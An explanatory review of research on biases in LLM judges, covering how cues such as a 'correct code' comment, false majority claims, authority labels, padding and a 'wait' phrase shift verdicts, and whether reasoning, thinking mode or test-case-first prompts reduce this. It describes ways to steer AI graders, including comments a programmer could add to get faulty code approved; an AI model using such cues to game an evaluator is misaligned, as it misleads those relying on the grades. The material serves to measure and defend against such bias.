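One of Qwen3-4B's explanations illustrates how a cue might turn into a reason. The task was to make all numbers in a list equal to the same palindrome with the smallest total change. Without the note, the judge cited as a possible flaw that candidate A checked only the 1,000 palindromes closest to the median. It chose B, which it considered correct but slow. With the note, it described A's method as correct and efficient, treated B's slowness as decisive, and chose A. The second verdict happened to be right. This is only an illustration, because Qwen3-4B repeated its own verdict just 77% of the time on medium-difficulty code-writing tasks without any note.

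### Asking for explanations and fixes can make a judge too strict

Two studies by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen show that a more demanding prompt can change how strict a judge is. The judge reads a description of what a program should do, then the program, and says whether the program meets the description. The shortest prompt requests only "yes" or "no". A second prompt also requests an explanation, and a third requests an explanation and a corrected program if the answer is "no". The verdict comes first in all three, so none of them has the judge reason before it scores, but they resemble many real code-review prompts.

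Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested three judges on correct programs only. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the programs with the shortest prompt, 78.0% when it also had to explain, and 89.0% when it had to explain and fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of wrong rejections rose from 22.0% with the shortest prompt to 33.0% with the longest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 40.9% to 47.0%. Because the test included no incorrect programs, it couldn't show whether the judges also caught more bugs with the longer prompts.

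The follow-up by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy version, for a total of more than 1,400 programs from three benchmarks. The table shows the HumanEval results for the shortest prompt, the prompt that also asks for an explanation, and the prompt that asks for both an explanation and a fix, in that order.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
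|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 58.5%, 73.2% | 2.4%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2%, 34.1%, 36.0% | 2.4%, 1.2%, 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 23.2%, 34.1% | 8.5%, 7.3%, 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3%, 86.6%, 84.1% | 17.1%, 6.7%, 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9%, 31.1%, 48.8% | 6.7%, 14.6%, 4.9% |

Every judge rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones with the longest prompt than with the shortest. In signal detection theory, this is mainly a change of criterion, meaning that the judges became stricter about accepting any program. For GPT-4o, the longest prompt prevented four wrong acceptances but caused 77 more wrong rejections, which cut overall accuracy from 86% to 63%. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient.

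The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study but 26.2% in the second.

A request for a later explanation can change a verdict that comes first, because the judge reads the whole prompt before it answers. The longest prompt contains instructions only for what to do after a "no", which may suggest that there is a fault to find. In the 2026 study, nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed a logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it had answered "no" and then described the program as acceptable. Explaining first might have led it to the right verdict in those cases.

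Jin and Chen tested two prompts of that kind in 2025. In one, the judge lists what the description requires, checks the code against each item and then decides. In the other, it summarises what the program should do, describes what the code actually does and compares the two. Neither prompt has the judge propose a fix. Across three judges and three benchmarks, the judges recognised more correct programs with these prompts than with the shortest one in 14 of 18 comparisons, fewer in three and the same number in one. On HumanEval, the second prompt raised the share of correct programs that GPT-4o recognised from 52.4% to 85.4%. These tests again used only correct programs, so a prompt that just made the judge more lenient would have scored as well.

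The 2026 study's remedy is a filter that runs code when the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix changes nothing or makes things worse. Averaged over the five judges, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while wrong acceptances rose by a percentage point or two for most judges. However, the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who already has good tests has much less need for a judge.

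Newer models also become stricter with longer prompts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models 600 answers to difficult questions, together with the verified solutions. With the longest prompt, the share of errors that were wrong acceptances fell by 28.9 points, but accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, barely changed. A typical judge made only about 21 errors, so the shift amounts to roughly six verdicts per judge, though it could affect many more on a harder task. Reasoning alone does not explain the effect, because the longest prompt also added principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure.

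### When to add a reasoning prompt

A reasoning prompt is worth trying when the judge calls too many ties, or when it gives its verdict with little or no analysis and the answers can be checked by working through them, as in mathematics or code. It needs only one call, but the judge writes a paragraph or more instead of a single word, which takes more time and money at scale. If the criteria are already precise, the result of Yamauchi and colleagues suggests that the extra text may not help much.

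Asking the judge to reason first is much less dependable as a remedy for a known bias. It might somewhat reduce a bias toward formatting, but it could worsen a bias toward padding. If the bias comes from a label or note that the judge doesn't need, deleting it is easier and more certain to work than asking the judge to reason carefully despite it.

In structured output, the verdict should be the last field, after the analysis. Asking the judge to compare what the answer does with what it should do is better than telling it to find faults. Any request for a fix can go in a separate call after the verdict.

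The tester should then run the old and new prompts through the same paired test, on both right and wrong answers, and collect the verdicts the same way each time. If accuracy rises but the cue still changes as many verdicts, the new prompt may be worth keeping for its accuracy, but the bias needs another remedy. The tester should count ties and unusable outputs separately, because a change in either can look like a change in judgement. The test also has to be large enough. With 400 pairs, Soumik could reliably detect only changes in agreement of about 4 to 5 points, and four of the five judges changed by 2 points or less.

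## Using a model trained to reason as the judge

Developers train a reasoning model to work through the answer before giving its verdict, so it does this even without the reasoning prompt that an ordinary model may need. In the usual training method, the model attempts many math and coding problems and receives a reward when its final answer is right. It learns habits that help it succeed more often, such as rechecking a step or trying a second method. Its chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and many providers hide it from the user.

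A judge with those habits seems more likely to notice that the `largest` function fails on negative numbers. But the training rewards right answers to problems, not fair grades, and it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore a comment like "correct code".

### Why siblings make the fairest comparison

Reasoning models tend to be newer and larger than the ordinary models researchers compare them with, so a smaller bias could come from those differences rather than from reasoning. A fairer test compares models from the same family with and without reasoning. The closest comparison uses a single model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, usually called thinking mode, because the model has learned the same things in both conditions. Comparing two separately trained versions of one base model is less controlled, since the extra training may have changed more than the reasoning.

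Being able to turn a model's thinking on and off doesn't guarantee a clean comparison either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning in their visible text after the user turns thinking off. The amount of reasoning with thinking on also varies between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average chain of thought ranged from 33 tokens (about a sentence) for a Claude model to 2,639 (several pages) for Qwen3.5.

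### DeepSeek-R1 and its siblings

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2025), Wang, Lou and colleagues tested five judges, including two pairs that each matched a reasoning model with a closely related ordinary model. The first pair was DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built on the same base. The second was R1-70B and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek made R1-70B by training Llama 3.3 70B further on reasoning written by R1. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, had no reasoning counterpart.

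The researchers used four cues: a claim that most people favour the wrong answer, an expert endorsement of it, the order of the answers, and an irrelevant sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". They tried each cue on four sets of answer pairs with a known preferred answer, and on exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. For the exam questions, the judge picks one of ten options, which is more like answering questions than evaluating answers, and these questions make up half of the study.

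The table shows accuracy on the preference sets without and with the false majority.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% → 37% | 71% → 54% | 74% → 58% | 63% → 50% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% → 25% | 78% → 42% | 75% → 45% | 62% → 43% | 32.5 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 73% → 29% | 70% → 35% | 65% → 53% | 62% → 42% | 27.8 |
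| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% → 19% | 67% → 35% | 85% → 55% | 68% → 40% | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 65% | 72% → 65% | 79% → 72% | 65% → 61% | 7.3 |

These results contradict the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from them, that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to majority opinion. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets, and R1-70B lost less than Llama on three. The results do support the paper's weaker claim that reasoning is no safeguard. R1 still lost half its accuracy on one set, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, lost far less than either reasoning model.

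On the exam questions, R1 was steadier than V3, but R1-70B was less steady than Llama. Under the false-majority cue, R1 kept 82% of its answers in both mathematics and chemistry, compared with 76% and 74% for V3. R1-70B kept only 48% and 47%, compared with 64% and 55% for Llama. It is best to set aside the history and psychology figures for this cue, because each reasoning model has identical numbers in both subjects, which is probably a copying error.

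The results for expert endorsements were similarly split. Averaged over the four subjects, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 (11 points versus 22), but R1-70B lost more than Llama (20 versus 14). R1-70B learned to reason by imitating R1's text, which may explain why reasoning helped it less, though two pairs of models are too few to tell.

On the preference sets, the endorsement often raised accuracy. R1's accuracy on Emerton, for example, rose from 68% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts the judge to check more thoroughly. But the endorsement was always attached to the wrong answer, so a bias against citations would also raise accuracy, and the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study show that bias.

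The study also reports that reasoning models prefer whichever answer comes last. R1 shows this preference, but V3 shows it much more strongly. On Emerton, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came second, while V3 was right 39% and 93% of the time. Averaged over the four sets, the gap between the two orders was 11 points for R1 and about 35 for V3.

The researchers proposed that a reasoning model prefers the second answer because it treats the first as a draft and the second as the conclusion. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the DeepSeek models chose the later answer more often. They call this superficial reflection bias. V3 reacted similarly, which the researchers attributed to the DeepSeek models' shared training data. The phrase does seem to work as a cue, but the experiment doesn't show that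 reasoning causes the bias.

Small differences in this study mean little, because the uncued results vary a lot between experiments. R1's uncued accuracy in chemistry was 76% in the majority experiment and 95% in the one with irrelevant sentences, though the task should have been the same. R1's advantage over V3 under a false majority is more believable because it appears in all four preference sets.

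### The same model with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025), switching thinking on and off in three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested the effect of cues only on the largest model. The answer pairs came from RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is known. Its four categories are ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning (mostly mathematics and code).

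Five of the cues were the order of the answers, a claim that 90% of people prefer one of them, a label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", a demographic label, and an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. Depending on the cue, the judge kept 83% to 91% of its verdicts with thinking off and 91% to 94% with thinking on.

Those averages hide large differences between categories. The consistency figures below are averages over the five cues, calculated from the paper's results.

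| Category | Verdicts kept, thinking off → on | Uncued accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% → 95.3% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 80.2% → 85.0% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 92.0% → 94.1% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 83.2% → 96.1% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Thinking made the judge's verdicts much more consistent on mathematics and code but made little difference on ordinary chat, where they were already consistent. The gain in the reasoning category comes partly from higher accuracy. If a judge is right on 96.1% of pairs both with and without a cue, at most 7.8% of its verdicts can differ, because a changed verdict must be wrong in one of the two conditions. At 77.1% accuracy, up to 45.8% could differ. Higher accuracy therefore limits how often a cue can change the verdict, even if the judge has not learned to ignore the cue.

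On the difficult chat pairs, which contain a tempting wrong answer, thinking raised accuracy by almost 19 points. But the cues still changed 15% of verdicts, and with the "ChatGPT"-style labels the judge's consistency fell slightly, from 85.7% to 83.7%.

Jayarao and colleagues did not measure how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the improvement may be a reduction in noise. One possible sign of this is that consistency rose almost as much with the sentence about the animal shelter (4.6 points), which gives no reason to prefer either answer, as with the majority claim (5.2 points).

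The researchers tested length separately, by padding the worse answer in pairs whose answers can be verified. The score rose from 73.9% to 83.5%, with gains in both categories tested, difficult chat and reasoning. Padding was still the most damaging cue with thinking on. Because only the worse answers were padded, a judge that had started to penalise long answers would also have scored higher.

Thinking took less computation than the alternatives. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it needed 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation of a plain verdict, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt needed 7 to 9 times that of a plain verdict and improved accuracy less. But thinking didn't help enough when the model was too weak for the job. The smallest Qwen3 got 44.5% of the difficult chat pairs right with thinking off and 46.6% with it on, both worse than guessing.

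### JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, the broadest comparison of the three. The benchmark has 4,504 answer pairs covering 12 cues, including length, citations, formatting, a confident tone, flattery, specific-looking details and statements of gender or race. For most cues, a model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer had the appealing feature and the better answer lacked it. The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present. It leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, which helps to separate bias from plain error.

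Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias, citing the much lower bias rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo (35.2%) and the small Qwen2.5-7B (26.9%). But the latter two are weaker models in general, and the test included no closely related model to compare with any of the first three. The closest to a fair comparison is with Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without built-in reasoning.

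| Judge | Sensitivity rate (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% (9.3–11.2) | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% (10.8–12.9) | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.3% (11.3–13.4) | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% (11.4–13.5) | 437 | 340 | 2.2 |

Kimi-K2's sensitivity rate is practically the same as those of R1 and o4-mini. That rate includes chance flips and leaves out verdicts that the cue turned from wrong to right. The last column, calculated from the published counts, subtracts those corrections from the verdicts that turned from right to wrong. By that measure, Kimi-K2 lost less than half as much accuracy as R1 or o4-mini. This doesn't prove that Kimi-K2 is fairer, because opposite reactions to different cues can cancel out in the total, but it does show that the case for reasoning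 rests mostly on comparisons with weak models.

Kimi-K2 and the reasoning models had different weaknesses. Swapping the answers overturned 25.4% of Kimi-K2's right verdicts, compared with 7.9% for R1 and 9.1% for o4-mini, and a false majority also affected Kimi-K2 more. Length affected the reasoning models more, overturning 22.5% of right verdicts for R1 and 30.5% for o4-mini, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2. Soumik similarly found that reasoning prompts moved most judges towards the longer answer. However, this comparison doesn't include versions of the same model with and without reasoning training, so the cause could be any difference between these models.

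The benchmark also includes the "wait" phrase, which overturned 11.4% of R1's correct verdicts, 8.5% of o4-mini's and 8.7% of Kimi-K2's, but 33.7% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model. Vulnerability to the phrase is therefore not specific to judges that reason.

### Newer models and more reasoning effort

R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all date from early 2025, and the judges available in late 2026 behave differently. In Lukassen and colleagues' October 2026 test, none of the 2026 judges was biased towards the answer a majority was said to favour, a cue that had halved R1's accuracy on one set. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain this, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B had it switched off, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it at low effort. In one published example, Sonnet 5.5 still wrote in its short explanation that a 90% majority was no evidence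 of accuracy, and chose the better answer.

The two judges with hidden reasoning were also no less biased overall. They made 11.3 and 9.7 errors per 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the other three made between 8.6 and 9.7. The judges aren't versions of the same model with and without hidden reasoning, and all five wrote an explanation before the verdict, so this is only weak evidence about reasoning itself.

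Most current models have a setting for how much to reason, but raising it does not reliably make them better judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran their ten recent reasoning models at low and medium effort and found no effect on the judges' accuracy or leniency. Their judges were given the verified solution, so they had little left to work out. Grading mathematical proofs requires more reasoning, but there too the benefit depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs both at its default setting and at high effort, which cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, improved from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest.

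More reasoning effort can even make a judge worse. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had GPT-5.6 models judge the work of AI agents that operate a computer. At maximum effort, the best judge scored 97.0% at identifying which subgoal the agent was pursuing, compared with 98.4% for people. It scored 61.9% at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, against 91.6% for people. For two of the three models, the feasibility score generally fell as effort rose, apparently because the models became too optimistic.

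Raising the effort setting may also fail to make a model reason. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 forced choices between two options and recorded how often it visibly reasoned. It never did at low effort, did so in 3.3% of 720 runs at high effort, and did so in 21.8% at maximum effort. Comparing low with high effort here would therefore mostly compare runs without visible reasoning. The model's tendency to stick to one position did not consistently rise or fall with effort.

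Grading the same answers repeatedly is another way to use extra computation. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models score their own solutions many times and counted how often a wrong solution ranked at least as high as a right one. If this happens with probability p for a given pair, the expected error splits into two parts.

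```
p = p² + p(1 − p)
    p²        systematic misranking
    p(1 − p)  variation between rankings
```

If the model misranks a pair 80% of the time, averaging more scores will usually push p towards 1, which removes the variation but not the mistake. In the experiments, variation generally kept falling as computation increased, while systematic misranking levelled off. The researchers estimate that systematic misranking would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. This estimate includes all systematic mistakes, not just reactions to cues.

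### Does it matter whether the answer can be checked?

Judges are steadier where an answer can be checked, whether or not they reason. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) sent six current judges the same prompts twice. The three most consistent repeated 98% or 99% of their verdicts on mathematics and science, and between 91% and 97% on open-ended prompts. In the 2025 study of DeepSeek's models, the false majority lowered V3's results by an average of 32.5 points on the preference sets but by only 2 points in mathematics and 6 in chemistry, and V3 was working without a reasoning mode throughout.

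It is less clear whether reasoning adds more protection on checkable questions. The thinking-mode study supports the idea, with a gain of 13 points in the reasoning category and almost none in chat, although the judge already kept 95% of its verdicts in chat and had little room to improve. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, also found larger gains from thinking on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended writing. Small models gained most, while the benefit for larger ones was limited. According to the paper, thinking may even amplify the larger models' biases.

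R1 is the counterexample, with a 12-point advantage over V3 under a false majority on the preference sets. In mathematics and chemistry, the two models' average losses differed by less than two points. So reasoning can help on matters of preference, at least when the cue is crude and badly affects the non-reasoning model. The moral-judgement study found something similar in five newer models, where thinking made verdicts less dependent on people's demographic details in three and more dependent in none.

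A model may also fail to check a claim that it could check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources influenced a model when they described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics. With thinking on or off, the impossible statistics influenced Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B about as much as valid ones did. Thinking made Haiku less responsive to persuasive presentation in general, but it didn't make any of the models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The paper tested how models weigh sources, not how they grade, but a judge faces the same problem when an answer states figures confidently.

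This suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends less on whether a question is about fact or preference than on whether the judge reaches its own answer to compare with the candidate's. Reasoning helps most when it produces such an answer, as in a short calculation or a small program. It helps less when the question is too hard for the judge, when the judge accepts a claim without testing it, or when the cue is something like tone, where there may be no separate result to compare.

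Thinking mode is therefore a sensible default for grading mathematics or code. The tester should start at low effort and raise it only if accuracy improves on their own items. For essays and open-ended answers, the tester should run the paired test in both modes and record how much the judge actually reasoned. Testers should also check whether reasoning was on in published results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in a large set of judges, but it switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others, so its figures don't describe those models with reasoning on.

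## Having the judge write test cases first

Reasoning helps most when it gives the judge an answer of its own to compare with the candidate's. For code, the judge can get one by writing test cases before it sees the program. The main evidence on whether this reduces bias comes from a study by Moon and colleagues, released in May 2025 and published in March 2026.

### The biases that test cases had to fix

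The study uses 200 problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The problems come from AtCoder Beginner Contests, programming competitions with fairly easy tasks. For each problem, Moon and colleagues picked an incorrect program that ran but gave wrong output, because a judge could too easily spot one that fails to compile.

Six general-purpose judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1) graded the programs in all five languages. The table shows how much each cue changed their accuracy, averaged over judges, languages, and both correct and incorrect programs. The figures for the first and last cues are calculated from the published results.

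| Cue | Mean absolute deviation | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| The comment "correct code" | 16.2 points | Approval |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe the code | 15.3 | Rejection |
| A comment that a beginner wrote the code | 5.6 | Rejection |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 4.3 | Approval |
| An unused function | 3.1 | None |
| A comment that an expert wrote the code | 1.7 | Approval, for some judges |

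The two-word comment had about nine times the effect of the expert comments, although those also described the solution as correct. The effect was largest on the Llama models. The comment raised Llama 3.1 8B's approval rate from 12.0% to 46.4% for correct Python programs and from 5.3% to 28.2% for incorrect ones. The published version of the study adds two CodeLlama models, which specialise in code. With the comment, the larger one approved every correct Python program and 98% of the incorrect ones.

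Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the six judges, but adding eight to each Python program raised the share of incorrect programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash approved from 36.5% to 53%. Random variable names made Gemini more lenient if they had at least two letters, and longer names had a stronger effect.

The ordinary prompt in this study is already a reasoning prompt, so the test-case experiment compares reasoning alone with reasoning about test cases. It doesn't show how test cases compare with a verdict-only prompt.

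### How the procedure works

The model writes at least three test cases from the task description in one call, then checks the program against them in a second call by reading the code, without running it. The first prompt forbids explanation, so the model has to state each expected output without showing its working. The second prompt says that a correct program should give the right output on all the test cases and handle relevant edge cases.

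One of the programming problems in the study shows how this could work. A house has a single socket, and each power strip has A sockets. The program must print the smallest number of strips that gives at least B free sockets. One incorrect submission prints 0 whenever B is less than A. With A = 4 and B = 10, the right answer is 3, and the program prints 3. With A = 4 and B = 3, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 0. The second test case exposes the mistake if the judge correctly works out what the program would print.

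The judge should write the test cases before reading the code. If a single prompt shows the program and asks for tests, the tests may copy the program's mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests written from faulty code caught only about 14% of faults, down from 25%. The two-call design avoids this problem and also keeps the cue away from the test writer.

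### What happened to Gemini 2.0 Flash

Moon and colleagues tried the procedure with one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the Python programs. The table shows how many points each cue changed the judge's accuracy by, first with the ordinary prompt and then with test cases. A cue that makes the judge more lenient raises accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on incorrect ones.

| Cue | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
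|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +8.4 → +8.1 | −11.7 → −6.7 |
| Expert author | +1.7 → +3.6 | −3.3 → −1.0 |
| Random variable names | +4.7 → +5.7 | −11.7 → −7.4 |
| Unused function | +1.9 → +4.0 | −6.7 → −5.2 |
| Misleading comments | −10.8 → −3.3 | +13.0 → +3.4 |
| Beginner author | −3.7 → −0.6 | +4.3 → −0.7 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 5.2 → 4.2 | 8.4 → 4.1 |

When the judge wrote test cases first, all six effects shrank on incorrect programs, but only three shrank on correct ones. The effect of misleading comments shrank the most. With the ordinary prompt, these comments reduced approvals by 10.8 points on correct programs and 13.0 on incorrect ones. With test cases, the reductions were 3.3 and 3.4 points.

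When the judge wrote test cases first, the comment "correct code" still shifted its verdicts towards approval by an average of 7.4 points across correct and incorrect programs, down from about 10. The comment raised approvals of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before, but its effect on incorrect programs fell from 11.7 points to 6.7.

The other cues follow the same pattern. Misleading comments and beginner authorship, which usually lead to rejection, had an average effect of 8.0 points with the ordinary prompt and 1.7 with test cases. For the four cues that made Gemini more lenient, the average fell only from 6.3 to 5.2.

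A possible reason is that misleading comments misstate what the program is supposed to do, while test cases restate the true task. If a comment says that the program counts strips when it should count sockets, the judge can check that claim against a list of inputs and expected outputs. "Correct code" doesn't describe the task. It may just make the judge check the program less carefully, which test cases don't prevent.

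### The cost in accuracy

Without any cue, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. The judge became stricter, much like the code reviewers that Jin and Chen asked for explanations and fixes. It approved 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%, and rejected 69.7% of the incorrect ones, up from 63.5%. It also got worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Its sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, dropped from 1.18 to 0.87.

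Although its bias was smaller, the test-case prompt was still less accurate than the ordinary prompt in all six cued conditions, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. When every program carried the "correct code" cue, for example, accuracy was 70.0% with the ordinary prompt and 67.5% with the test-case prompt.

Someone who mainly wants to keep bad code out might still prefer the test-case prompt. Among incorrect programs that carried the "correct code" comment, it lowered the approval rate from 48.2% with the ordinary prompt to 37.0%. But it also raised the share of correct programs with the comment that were wrongly rejected, from 11.9% to 28.1%. Many judges already miss few bugs, so being stricter would help them little and may make them reject much more good work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in the language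 Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, while the twelve wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

### Is "modest" a fair summary?

Mean absolute deviation, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, fell from 6.8 points to 4.1. Moon and colleagues call this 39% reduction "modest", which understates it. But about three-quarters of the reduction comes from the two cues that lead to rejection. The improvement was modest for the cues that make the judge lenient, which are the ones a programmer would add to get bad code approved.

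The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and each figure in the table comes from about 200 programs. If each cue changed about one verdict in five, the improvement for a single cue, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, would have a standard error of about 3 points. The improvement of about 8.5 points for misleading comments would be nearly three standard errors, but the improvement of about 2.7 points for "correct code" would be less than one and could easily be due to chance.

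Testing one model and one language can show that writing test cases doesn't reliably remove bias, but not how much it usually helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly less biased than the other five general-purpose judges, which left less bias to remove. The Python programs were also the shortest, about a third as long as the C++ ones and a fifth as long as the Java ones, so they were probably the easiest to trace by reading. A stronger model might write better tests and trace the code more accurately, and the procedure might then reduce accuracy less or even improve it.

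Newer judges still have some of these biases. The published version of *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for code judges, reports that all the models it tested, including several reasoning models, were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

### Good reasoning, wrong verdict

The paper's case studies show what a judge writes when a cue changes its verdict. The researchers don't name the judge. It doesn't mention test cases in its explanations, so it was probably given the ordinary reasoning prompt.

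In the first set, the judge graded the incorrect power-strip program four times. Without a cue, it found that the program prints 0 when it should print 1, and rejected it. With the comment "# correct code" at the top, it found the same mistake, writing "though logically it should be 1" in brackets, but approved the program. Here the comment seems to have changed how much the mistake counted toward the verdict.

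When a comment said that a recognised authority had written the code, the judge wrote that the output "should be 1" in this situation but approved the program without mentioning that it prints 0. Moon and colleagues class this as sound reasoning followed by a wrong verdict, but the judge could also have misread the program. When the variable names were random, the judge's reasoning itself was wrong, as it described the output of 0 as correct.

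Test cases might help if either of the last two explanations is right. A test that expects 1 would make it harder for the judge to overlook the 0 or call it correct. Test cases seem less likely to help if the first explanation is right, because a judge that can find a mistake and dismiss it in brackets could also dismiss a failed test.

The second set uses a correct program that calculates how long a group of N people needs to travel through six cities. The vehicle with the smallest capacity limits how many people can travel each minute. The program divides N by that capacity, rounds up, subtracts 1 and adds 5. The judge approved it without a cue but rejected it when the researchers added misleading comments, a beginner comment or an unused function. Each time, it objected that the program should add 4 instead of subtracting 1 and adding 5, although both give the same result.

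A single test case would expose this mistake. With five people and a smallest capacity of 2, the program gives 3 − 1 + 5 = 7, and the judge's formula also gives 3 + 4 = 7. This is consistent with the finding that test cases helped most against cues that lead to rejection, although a few examples can't establish the cause.

### Hypothesis 1: some expected outputs are wrong

Moon and colleagues didn't investigate why the procedure lowered accuracy or left so much bias. One possible cause is that the model wrote faulty test cases. If it gets each expected output right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that all k of them are right is

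```
p^k        for example, 0.9^3 = 0.73
```

If each test case has a 90% chance of being right, about 27% of three-test sets contain at least one wrong expected output. A judge that requires every test to pass would reject a correct program in all those cases. The share of faulty sets rises quickly as the number of tests grows.

| Each expected output right | All 3 right | All 5 right | All 10 right |
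|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A fairly low rate of errors in the expected outputs could explain the extra rejections of correct programs. Approvals of correct programs fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, a relative fall of one-fifth. If wrong expected outputs were the only cause and the judge always wrote three test cases, an error in about one expected output in 14 would be enough. The true error rate could be higher, because a judge may notice that a test is wrong and ignore it.

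Letting a program fail one test would protect correct programs but would also let more bugs through. If each expected output is again right 90% of the time, and a program is rejected only when it fails at least two of three tests, a correct program would be rejected less than 3% of the time. But if a program has a bug that shows up on 40% of inputs, three tests with correct expected outputs would catch it 78% of the time when one failure is enough to reject it, and only 35% of the time when two are needed.

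Data from small models suggest that 90% can be optimistic. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters write up to three test cases from competition problems. The researchers checked each expected output by running several accepted programs on the same input, and kept only inputs on which those programs agreed. The smaller model's expected outputs matched the programs' outputs 44% of the time on one set of problems and 28% on another, and the larger model's matched 59% and 50% of the time. Only 2.5% to 11.5% of calls produced a set in which every test case passed this check. Neither model reasoned at length before answering, and current large models should do much better.

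When an LLM writes a faulty test case, the error is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty test cases that GPT-4.1-nano wrote from task descriptions. On six of seven benchmarks, 80% to 91% of them had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash not to show any reasoning, which may have made such errors more common because the model couldn't work through the calculation before stating the answer.

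The prompt may also have encouraged invalid inputs. It lists empty inputs, special characters and negative values as examples of edge cases, but competition problems usually rule these out. In the power-strip problem, A is always between 2 and 20 and B between 1 and 20. A test with A = −1 would be meaningless, and a correct program could fail it.

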